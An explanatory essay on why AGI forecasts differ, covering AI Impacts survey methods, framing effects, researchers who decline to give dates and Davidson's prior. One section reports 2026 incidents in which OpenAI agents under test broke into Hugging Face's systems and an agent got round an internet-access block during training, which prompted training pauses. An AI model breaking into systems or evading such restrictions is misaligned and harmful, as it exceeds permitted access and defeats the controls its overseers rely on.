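After 20 years, Ana's probability is 90% and Ben's is 10%, so the average is 50% and the group's median is 20 years. That is much closer to Ana's median than to Ben's, because she is nearly certain by then. But the average can't reach 90% until Ben's probability is about 80%, which takes about 80 years. The combined curve is much wider than Ana's because it includes their disagreement as well as their individual doubts, so it doesn't describe what either of them believes.

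Adamczewski found problems with the fitted curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But using more flexible curves hardly changed the overall results.

The method of combining the curves matters more. Adamczewski tried using the median probability for each year instead of the average. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, arguing that they describe much the same event and that people had mostly reported the earlier date.

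| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, middle probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His reconstruction puts the FAOL median six years earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 looks absurd because of how the forecasts were averaged. Most respondents consider full automation of labor (FAOL) nearly certain by 2500, but a substantial minority still give it a low probability, which holds the average down. For 2080 and 2100, respondents split into two large groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so few hold a view close to the average.

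Adamczewski had very little confidence that using the middle respondent was an improvement, so his estimate of 2073 isn't a correction of AI Impacts' estimate of 2047. His recommendation to report a range is more useful, and he would say that the experts think automation of all tasks or jobs is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Even that range leaves out a lot of disagreement, since a quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

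### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the gap can't be due to asking different kinds of researcher. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities.

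One possible explanation for the 69-year gap is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question might have allowed for wars or bans, but this would explain such a large gap only if they thought a huge disruption was quite likely.

The FAOL question may also have made people think about hard cases. Before giving a date, they considered four jobs and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The AI researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which resemble their own work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). After picturing a job that seems very hard to automate, a person might well choose a later date for all jobs.

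When Grace and colleagues tested the questions, they also found that people may read them differently. Some may think of physical work when asked about jobs but not when asked about tasks. Others may give the date when they expect employers to replace all workers, although the question is only about feasibility. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that respondents might expect people to bar AI from at least one job. Such a ban would delay full automation indefinitely, even if machines could do every job.

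The answers about mathematics were similarly inconsistent. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years after their date for HLMI, even though HLMI has to be able to do every task, including this one. By December 2024, the median for such a problem was about 2054, twelve years after HLMI. The LEAP panel was less cautious, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

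Machines can't do every task until they can do the hardest ones. But respondents probably date high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from a general impression of how fast the field is moving, rather than by thinking about the hardest tasks it includes. If so, their answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) may be more carefully considered, since they had to think about particular jobs first. But thinking about one very hard case can also make people too pessimistic, so the FAOL date of 2116 isn't necessarily more accurate than the HLMI date of 2047.

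AI Impacts also estimated timelines less directly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If an area had covered half the distance in ten years, it would take another ten at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years people gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. However, this method assumes a constant pace, and most respondents thought progress in their area had sped up.

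### Asking for a year or for a chance

When AI Impacts asks about HLMI, it asks half of its respondents to name years for given probabilities and the other half to name probabilities for given years. Someone with a definite view should give matching answers to both versions, but in 2023 the first group's combined median was 2040 and the second group's was 2057.

The effect also appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them. In Adamczewski's figures, the median respondent in the first group thought the chance would reach 50% in 20 years. The median respondent in the second group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

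Nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate dates, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight. The well-known figure of 2047 therefore combines answers that differ by 17 years. Researchers were assigned to the versions at random, so differences between the groups can't explain the gap, just as they can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The most likely explanation is that most researchers have no date in mind before they open the questionnaire, and the numbers in the question influence the one they work out on the spot.

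### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between 2016 and 2022, the median for HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023 it had moved to 2047, and the FAOL median had come forward by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences and journals, but Grace and colleagues found that the newly invited researchers had similar opinions to the others, so the wider sample doesn't appear to explain the change.

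Forecasters can reasonably change their minds when machines suddenly become much better at conversation, but the same researchers barely changed their forecasts for narrower tasks. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Stranger still, respondents in 2023 expected HLMI 14 years sooner than respondents in 2016 had, yet the expected dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks on which Grace and colleagues compared the later surveys with 2016.

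In the December 2024 survey, the HLMI median moved another five years earlier, to 2042. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Forecasters who could foresee further moves in that direction should already have changed their forecasts, so the trend is not a reason to assume that the date will keep getting earlier. Dates can also get later, as they did in 2025 for one of the *AI 2027* forecasters.

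Averaging many forecasts doesn't correct errors that the forecasters share. AI researchers read the same papers and try the same new systems, so they can make the same mistakes. After ChatGPT's release, their median forecast moved 13 years earlier. If the 2023 median was about right, the 2022 median was that much too late, even though it combined 738 answers. Any one of these medians could be wrong by more than ten years.

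AI Impacts doesn't claim that kind of accuracy. In its *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, lists the inconsistency and unreliability of experts' predictions as a serious limitation. Individual answers vary so much that most must be far from correct, though she notes that this doesn't show whether the group as a whole is wrong. She defends the surveys by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of the decision-makers.

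Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% answered "a lot".

### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. These rates are fairly normal for such a large survey, and they matter less than whether people who answered expect different dates from people who didn't.

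AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. AI Impacts also looked up public information about many of the people who didn't reply, and found that people who had done their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to take part. Those who did take part expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than other respondents, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

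This check can't detect differences of opinion among people with similar backgrounds. If researchers who find the subject silly ignore the invitation, the survey will miss their views, whatever their sex or country. AI Impacts has looked closely at whether people worried about extinction are more likely to respond, and concluded that their responses have little effect on the median estimate of that risk. That doesn't show whether people who expect HLMI soon are more likely to respond to questions about dates.

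Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups shows how respondents' enthusiasm can affect a result. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended two conferences on AGI, 49% among those from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29% among the most-cited AI authors and 10% among members of a Greek professional association. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The median forecast was 2040 both for that group and for all respondents together, compared with 2048 for the philosophy group and 2050 for each of the other two.

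AI Impacts' surveys probably include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because, as Portfolio notes, these companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from such companies and from universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively fast. Including more company staff would probably make the surveys' dates earlier, but not necessarily more accurate. These staff see new systems first, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build AGI, and many would profit from it.

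Members of the public have given even earlier dates. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans about machines that could do almost all economically important tasks better than the typical person. The median predicted date was 2026. That year is nearly over, and no such machines exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a median date of 2060 for machines that could do almost everything people do.

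### Never, and no answer

The share of experts who say that machines will never match people depends heavily on the question. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a "never" box for each probability. Only 7 of the 170 ticked it for a 50% chance, but 28 ticked it for 90%. Those who ticked it only for 90% were saying that they would never be that sure of HLMI, not that it was impossible. Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of their average dates, which made those averages earlier.

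A vote at a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the workshop that gave AI its name, produced a very different result. The audience included every surviving participant of the original workshop. When asked when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 of the 123 people who voted chose "never", and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a much higher standard than being able to do most professions, and some voters may have been thinking of consciousness. They also had only five options, one of which was "never".

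In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 3.9% said that nobody could ever build AGI, 22.3% said it already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% of all respondents also said that AGI would take a fundamental discovery. The last three figures add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% must have said both that AGI needs such a discovery and that it exists already or will within five years. The sample is small, but the overlap suggests that some researchers will give a date for AGI even when they think it depends on a discovery that nobody has made.

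Respondents to the AI Impacts survey answer with numbers, so anyone who thinks the answer is "never" has to express it as a very low probability or a very long wait. Some respondents who gave enormous numbers in 2023 may have meant "never". When AI Impacts asked for the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within fifty years, at least 15% of respondents gave 0%.

On average, 96% of the participants who saw an ordinary question in the 2023 survey answered it. The question they skipped most often was how many years it would take until machines could do an AI researcher's job, and 90% still answered it. But a researcher who thinks nobody can sensibly date AGI has little reason to start a questionnaire full of questions about dates. AI Impacts can't tell how many of the people who ignored its invitation felt that way and how many were just busy.

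## Why do some researchers refuse to give a date?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, expects machines to become more capable than people but usually refuses to say when. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he explains that earlier predictions went badly wrong, that there is no clear threshold for the machines to cross, and that AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs, which nobody can predict. Other researchers point out that forecasters get no practice at predicting when this kind of event will happen, and that the date depends on what companies and governments decide to do. Some worry that a published date will change people's behaviour or reach the public in a distorted form. Others think the date matters less than people suppose, because nobody needs it to start preparing.

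### A year, a probability or a public answer

Some researchers won't name a single year but will give a range. In 1977, McCarthy said AI would take five to 500 years, which meant it would arrive between 1982 and 2477. According to Russell's book, he added that the job needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, and that the Einsteins had to come first. At a 2018 conference in Prague, Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher then at Uber, gave an even wider range of "between 20 and 2,000 years", according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*. Even that is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, because it rules out human-level AI before 2038.

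Irakli Beridze, who ran the United Nations' centre for AI and robotics, refused to give even a range. He told the same conference that nobody could say "with any kind of authority or conviction" that AGI would arrive within a certain time, and that it might never arrive. McCarthy and Russell, by contrast, accept that it will arrive eventually.

Marek Rosa, the head of the AI company GoodAI, said in Prague that AGI could happen any day, but that he was not predicting it in three years or in thirty. On the last day of the event, several speakers named dates, mostly for fun, and one chose his own sixtieth birthday, 8 December 2026. Rosa said he had no idea, then picked ten years because, he said, anything can happen in that time. A person with no date in mind can easily end up in a list of forecasts this way.

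Other people have an estimate but prefer not to publish it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he was reluctant to share his feelings about dates, partly because he thought the subject was bad for people's mental health, but he admitted that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Ilya Sutskever gave no date in his Toronto speech in June 2025, but in November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was about five to twenty years away.

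Institutions can also decline to give a date. Sarma and colleagues write that they do not attempt a "definitive timeline" because such precision would be misleading. They still report other people's dates, including central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power. They rate how robust each kind of evidence is, giving "high" to trends in computing power and investment and "low" to specific dates.

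The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote with the backing of some thirty governments, describes several ways AI could develop by 2030 instead of choosing a year for AGI. Progress might level off, continue at about its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI systems take over more research. Even reports that avoid long-range dates can become outdated. Sarma and colleagues note that the first edition, from January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing faster than an annual report could follow.

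### Missing ideas

McCarthy's reason in 2007 was that AI still needed new fundamental ideas. David Deutsch makes a more general version of the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation, as the date of the next eclipse follows from the laws of motion. A prophecy is a claim about something nobody can know yet, which for Deutsch, following Popper, includes anything that depends on ideas nobody has had. In his 2012 essay, he allowed that AGI might need only one more idea, but he thought it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

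This argument holds only if AGI requires ideas that nobody has yet and past experience gives no useful hint of how long such ideas take to arrive.

Researchers have been poor judges of which ideas are missing. In 2007, McCarthy wrote that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. He also thought that AI was furthest from human level in common sense, and that progress there needed more new ideas. Language models have since learned most of what they know from text, including a good deal of common sense. They needed at least one new idea, the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But they also relied on neural networks, which McCarthy knew about and described as specialising in learning from experience.

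Russell noticed the same thing about machine vision and speech recognition. In *Stuart J. Russell*, an interview in Martin Ford's 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, he said that most recent breakthroughs were demonstrations of ideas from the late 1980s and early 1990s, which engineers had now combined with more data and faster hardware. He found it "something of a surprise" that the field had possessed the right tools for decades without using them properly. Anyone who said in 2005 that machine vision needed a fundamental discovery would have been largely wrong.

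In the same interview, Russell said that deep learning alone could not possibly organise long activities, such as going on a holiday or building a factory. AI systems built around deep learning can now plan and book a holiday with the help of ordinary software such as search engines, but nobody has let one build a factory unaided. In Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world?*, he said that half a dozen or more significant steps remained, but thought they could come "overnight". On a Carnegie Council podcast (2020), he was still describing problems that researchers would have to solve first. At least one item on his book's list, learning that builds up over time, is close to what people now call continual learning, and it remains unsolved.

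It is reasonable to think some ideas are missing, but nobody can reliably say how many. This makes it more uncertain how early or late the date could be. The last step could be an old idea that nobody has tried on a big enough computer, or an idea as hard to imagine today as calculus was to a hunter-gatherer.

The claim that past experience gives no hint at all is harder to support, and many people who expect breakthroughs give estimates anyway. One expert in The Conversation's 2023 collection of answers, *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?*, wrote that AGI would probably require "unpredictable breakthroughs", but thought that the Metaculus date of 2032 was too optimistic and that a survey's median of 2059 was plausible. Sutskever told Patel that AI had returned to an "age of research", after some years in which making systems bigger had been enough, and he still gave a range of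 five to twenty years.

These people aren't contradicting themselves, since a discovery that nobody can predict may still be more likely to take decades than centuries. Deutsch would call that estimate a prophecy, and he would be right that the number doesn't follow from a good explanation of how discoveries happen. But his own description of AGI as not imminent doesn't follow from one either. The argument is strong against a confident prediction of a single year but much weaker against a wide range.

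### No agreed finishing line

Pavel Kordik, a computer scientist in Prague, told the 2018 conference that human-level AI is very hard to define, "so it might come in five years or later". Russell similarly objects that machines are already better than people at some things, and that this list will keep growing. He told Ford that there will probably never be a moment when machines are simply comparable to people. Once a machine can read properly, it can read every book ever written, so it will pass people in some respects while still behind in others.

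IEEE Spectrum asked ten well-known technologists when computers would be "as capable as the brain". Their answers, in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), show how serious the problem is.

| Who answered | What they took the question to mean | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | Cheap hardware with a brain's raw computing power | Soon |
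| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Matching people wherever they are still ahead | By 2029 |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Reading and reasoning about new situations as fluently as people | 20 to 50 years |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people | Well over 100 years |
| Ruchir Puri, IBM engineer | Caring, empathy, sharing and ingenuity | No date |

Brooks openly changed the question before answering it. He and Schmidhuber may disagree about the future of AI, but their answers don't show it, because one is about cheap hardware and the other is about conscious robots, which could arrive a century later. Puri would say only that it would be a while before anyone could answer.

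Forecasters can deal with part of this problem by stating which definition they use, as the big surveys do. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AGI means doing every task as well as a human expert, the term is clear enough, however uneven a system's abilities are along the way. But that unevenness makes progress harder to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

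A shared definition wouldn't end the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates. They compare AI to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm, whose members don't yet agree on the right questions or what counts as evidence. More data might not settle such arguments until somebody finds a better way to frame them.

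Russell was willing to give a date when the target was clear. Ford asked him when a person in a random part of Manhattan could order a car with nobody in it and ride to another random address. Russell called this "a concrete question" and said people would be lucky to see the problem solved within five years, and it could well take longer. Five years later, in 2023, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco but not in Manhattan, so his caution was justified. The question was also easier because prototypes were already on the road. Still, researchers who object that AGI is undefined can reasonably ask what the questioner means by it, but once they have been told, the objection is a poor reason to refuse.

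### Experts who never find out

Experience makes people better at some kinds of judgement and hardly better at others. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared research on many professions and found that livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers and weather forecasters tend to judge well. Stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists tend to do much less well, even after long careers. Shanteau thought the difference lay mainly in the tasks. People judge better when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, find out whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts.

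Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly, expected to disagree about intuition. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that it deserves trust only if the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

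Dating AGI does badly on nearly all of these conditions.

| | Tomorrow's rain | AI test scores next year | The date of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often forecasters face the problem | Every day | Several times a year | Once |
| When they learn the answer | The next day | Within a year or two | Perhaps after they retire |
| Whether they agree on what counts | Almost always | Usually | Rarely |
| Whether they can split it into parts | Yes | Partly | Only by guessing some of the parts |

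Sarma and colleagues note that a forecaster could be very accurate about next year's test scores and still be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. Nobody has evidence about how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast. The researchers have done slightly better so far on short-range questions about test scores.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conditions don't rule out every method. Where the patterns are weak, a formula can do better than an expert because it applies them consistently. This is one attraction of models like Ajeya Cotra's, which replace a single guess about AGI with a calculation. But Cotra had no data for some of her inputs and had to estimate them by judgement. One was how much experience a network needs before it can run a company, and she got no more feedback on that estimate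 than anyone else gets on the date of AGI.

Forecasters' lack of feedback is a good reason to distrust their confidence, whether they predict early or late dates. Just before Beridze said that nobody could put AGI within a certain time frame, he said there was "absolutely no indication that we are anywhere near" it. That is also a judgement about timing, and he had no more practice at making such judgements than the people he was criticising.

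### Money, law and pauses

Nobody can work out the date from the technology alone, because people can speed the work up, slow it down or stop it. Several companies slowed down in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

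In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that got round a block on internet access during training. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

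A forecaster in 2024 could not have predicted the dates of any of these events, but they don't seem to have changed the date of AGI by much. Two weeks is about 0.2% of the 24 years that respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected to wait for HLMI. Later in the year, Zvi Mowshowitz was already comparing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its predecessors. The pauses are better evidence that companies will stop briefly when something goes wrong than that they will stop for long. They would matter more to someone who expects AGI within two years, especially if they became frequent.

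Money could have a much larger effect, since dates based on computing power, like Cotra's, depend heavily on how fast the biggest training runs grow. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, but they admit that another "AI winter", a long period of little funding and progress, remains plausible. Tighter credit, a shortage of computing power, a public backlash or new regulation could cause one.

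Human choices make the date impossible to forecast only if they affect it greatly and forecasters can't allow for them. Forecasters can allow for a choice by giving a date for each option, as the economist Robin Hanson did in IEEE Spectrum's 2017 collection. He expected computers as capable as brains within about a century if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they didn't. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of this kind because officials have to choose between policies. An official who is told only that something has a 20% chance of happening has little idea whether a particular policy would change that chance.

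People who refuse a date on these grounds may therefore still be willing to say how long AGI would take if funding kept growing and no government intervened. Such a forecast leaves out politics, so anyone who uses it will have to account for that separately.

### When a forecast changes what people do

A forecast about technology can affect the people who develop it. The best-known case is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies came to plan around the trend. Moore, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up.

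Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts can affect when AGI arrives. An early date may attract money and talented people, which could bring AGI sooner. It may also prompt regulation, which could delay AGI. A late date may discourage investment or make people complacent. Forecasters and AI developers often know one another, so they can also reinforce each other's mistakes.

Pessimistic forecasts have both encouraged and discouraged research. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark may have helped bring about atomic power by provoking Szilard to look for a way to get it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had fallen far short of its promises and that general-purpose robots were a mirage. The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank for about a decade. Sometimes people ignore a forecast, as American hospitals did when Geoffrey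 Hinton said they should stop training radiologists.

Chip companies could use Moore's law to work out roughly what their next chip had to achieve, and when. A prediction that AGI will arrive in 2035 doesn't help a company decide what to build next year, though the company might still hurry if it thinks its rivals believe the date.

Whether this is a good reason for silence depends on who is speaking. The head of a large AI company can move billions of dollars with a prediction, and a government's official forecast could start a race with another government. One more professor's guess, added to thousands of survey answers, probably changes nothing. Nobody knows whether a given date would do more to speed up AGI or slow it down, so a researcher who keeps quiet can't be sure that silence has the better effect.

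### What happened to Russell's date

Russell once broke his own rule against giving a date, according to *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020), which retells the story from *Human Compatible*. At a World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, someone asked him when superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might arrive. He guessed that it would come within his children's lifetime. He said this was "strictly off the record" and reminded his listeners that the meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article about his guess, under a headline about "sociopathic" robots that could overrun the human race "within a generation".

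According to a profile in the NZ Herald, Russell meant the next 70 or 80 years when he referred to his child's lifetime, and he thinks he is probably wrong. A generation is usually about 30 years, so the headline cut the time by more than half. Youth Time's *Will machines overtake humans* went further, reporting that he had predicted robots would overtake people in the "near future".

These reports may not have come from a private meeting. The book places the episode in January 2015, and the programme for the World Economic Forum's *A Brave New World?* (2015) lists Russell on an on-the-record panel that month, which was broadcast live. He may have spoken at a closed session the same week, and the programme doesn't show which occasion he had in mind.

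A researcher can also leave a misleading impression without giving a date. Gulf Times' *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite* quotes Russell telling a panel there that robots could already do "the complete laundry cycle", apart from finding the missing sock. In 2023, AI Impacts was still asking researchers when machines would be able to fold laundry.

Researchers in most sciences risk being misreported, so that risk doesn't justify refusing to give a date, but it does justify stating the estimate carefully. A spoken guess is easy to distort when it doesn't define what is being predicted or give a probability, and "within my children's lifetime" is so vague that a careless reader could take it to mean almost anything. Russell seems to have drawn much the same lesson, because he later published the estimate himself. In *Human Compatible* he gives his timeline as roughly eighty years,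 which he says is more conservative than the typical AI researcher's.

### Acting without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that companies should not build superhuman AI, because nobody knows how to make it safe. They think it is easy to predict that superhuman AI will come if people keep working on it, but hard to predict when. Similarly, someone who drops an ice cube into hot tea can be sure that it will melt without knowing to the second when it will be gone.

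*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of the letter Szilard wrote in 1939 to warn the American government about nuclear weapons. He could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The piece also stresses that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is far away, since it might take another ten years or the breakthrough might come tomorrow.

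Szilard's letter, which Albert Einstein signed, supports them up to a point. Szilard gave no date for a bomb, but he did call a chain reaction almost certain "in the immediate future", and he asked for cheap and sensible things, such as faster experiments and a secure supply of uranium. President Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with $6,000 for research. In July 1941, a group of British scientists known as the MAUD Committee estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The estimate was about a year and a half too early, but their report helped persuade Roosevelt to pursue the weapon seriously. He had taken the first steps without a date, but a date helped to justify the enormous effort that followed, even though it was wrong.

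In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell makes a related point without relying on a forecast for AI. He imagines that astronomers discover an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody knows how long it will take to find a way of deflecting it. When to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. The comparison is imperfect because the asteroid's arrival date is known.

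In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky tried to explain why people wait, using an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone did something about it 75% of the time, but students in groups often sat still, each taking the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem by making it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky thinks nothing will do the same for AGI, and that people who wait for everyone to agree it is close will wait too long.

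One commenter on the essay expected AGI to come later than Yudkowsky did. He agreed that useful safety research was possible now but doubted that anyone ought to feel urgency. So people who expect AGI at different times can support the same research. Work on making AI systems reliable is fairly cheap and is useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2090.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares want not just research but an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, which would sacrifice a great deal if the danger were remote. Someone who was sure that superhuman AI was three centuries away would have little reason to stop the work this year. Their case depends on a substantial chance that superhuman AI will arrive before people are ready for it, though not on a specific date. If getting ready would take thirty years, they need to know roughly whether the chance of it arriving within that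 time is one in two or one in a thousand, and any such estimate is a claim about timing.

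## What do those who give dates say in reply?

People who give dates for AGI mostly reply that everyone has to act on some view about timing. A school-leaver who trains as a translator, a parliament that schedules the first review of an AI law for 2036 and a ministry that plans pensions for 2060 all assume something about what machines will be able to do and when. If they never state that assumption, nobody can challenge it, and they may not notice when it turns out to be wrong.

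Suppose a course costs £30,000 and will raise a student's earnings by £100,000, or by nothing if machines take over the work first. On average, the course pays for itself if the chance of machines taking over first is below 70%. If she enrols for the money, she is acting as though the chance is below 70%, even if she has never thought about it.

But she doesn't need a date, or even to know whether the chance is 5% or 40%, because she would enrol either way. So the reply is strong against someone who claims that nothing can be said about timing, but much weaker against someone who says "probably not in the next ten years" and won't go further.

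### Numbers or vague words

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing forecasters, makes the best-known case for stating probabilities as numbers. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner describe how American intelligence analysts wrote in 1951 that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of the estimate, had meant odds of about 65%. His colleagues had all agreed to the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the risk. When he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

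Putting numbers on a forecast also lets people score it, which they can't do with a claim like "AGI may arrive sooner than we think". One common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if she is right and 0.64 if she is wrong. Over many forecasts, the person with the lowest average penalty has done best.

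Those who decline to give a date answer that a made-up number can mislead people more than no number. A figure such as 37% looks like a measurement. Other people repeat it without its definition or the doubts attached to it, and it can pull their own guesses towards it. The AI Impacts surveys give this answer some support, since changing how the question was asked moved researchers' median by 17 years. Tetlock's evidence also comes mostly from questions settled within a year or so. In his early research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, and most AGI forecasts extend further than that.

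A numerical forecast is hard to judge if it's unclear what the number refers to. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He later said that this had come true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Critics had taken him to mean all code everywhere, in which case he was wrong. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making predictions at all. But it asks for more precise ones, with intermediate predictions that people could check, and explains why AGI by early 2027 is unlikely.

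### A forecast from near-ignorance

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew hardly anything except how long people had been trying to build it. He called the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is the probability a person assigns before looking at detailed evidence.

The simplest version treats each year of research as one attempt that either succeeds or fails. Nobody knows the chance of success in a given year, but every failure is a reason to think it is low.

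1. Let the chance of success in the first year be 1/m.
2. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year has fallen to 1/(m + n).
3. The chance that the next k years all fail is (m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … and so on, with k fractions in all. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1).
4. The chance of success within those k years is everything else, or k/(m + n + k − 1).

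The Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956, so n is now 70.

| Value of m | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance within 20 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.4% | 22% | 71 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 11% | 169 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% | 369 |

Choosing m means deciding how likely the founders of the field were to succeed straight away. Setting it at 2 gives a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. It also implies an even chance of success in 1956, which is hard to believe for such an ambitious project. Davidson looked at how long people had taken to reach other ambitious goals in science and technology, and preferred values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate.

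Counting calendar years is also questionable, because far more people work on AI now than in 1975. Davidson tried counting researchers' effort and computing power instead, which places more of the attempts in recent years and raises the estimated chance of success soon. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, and he thought anything from 1% to 18% was reasonable.

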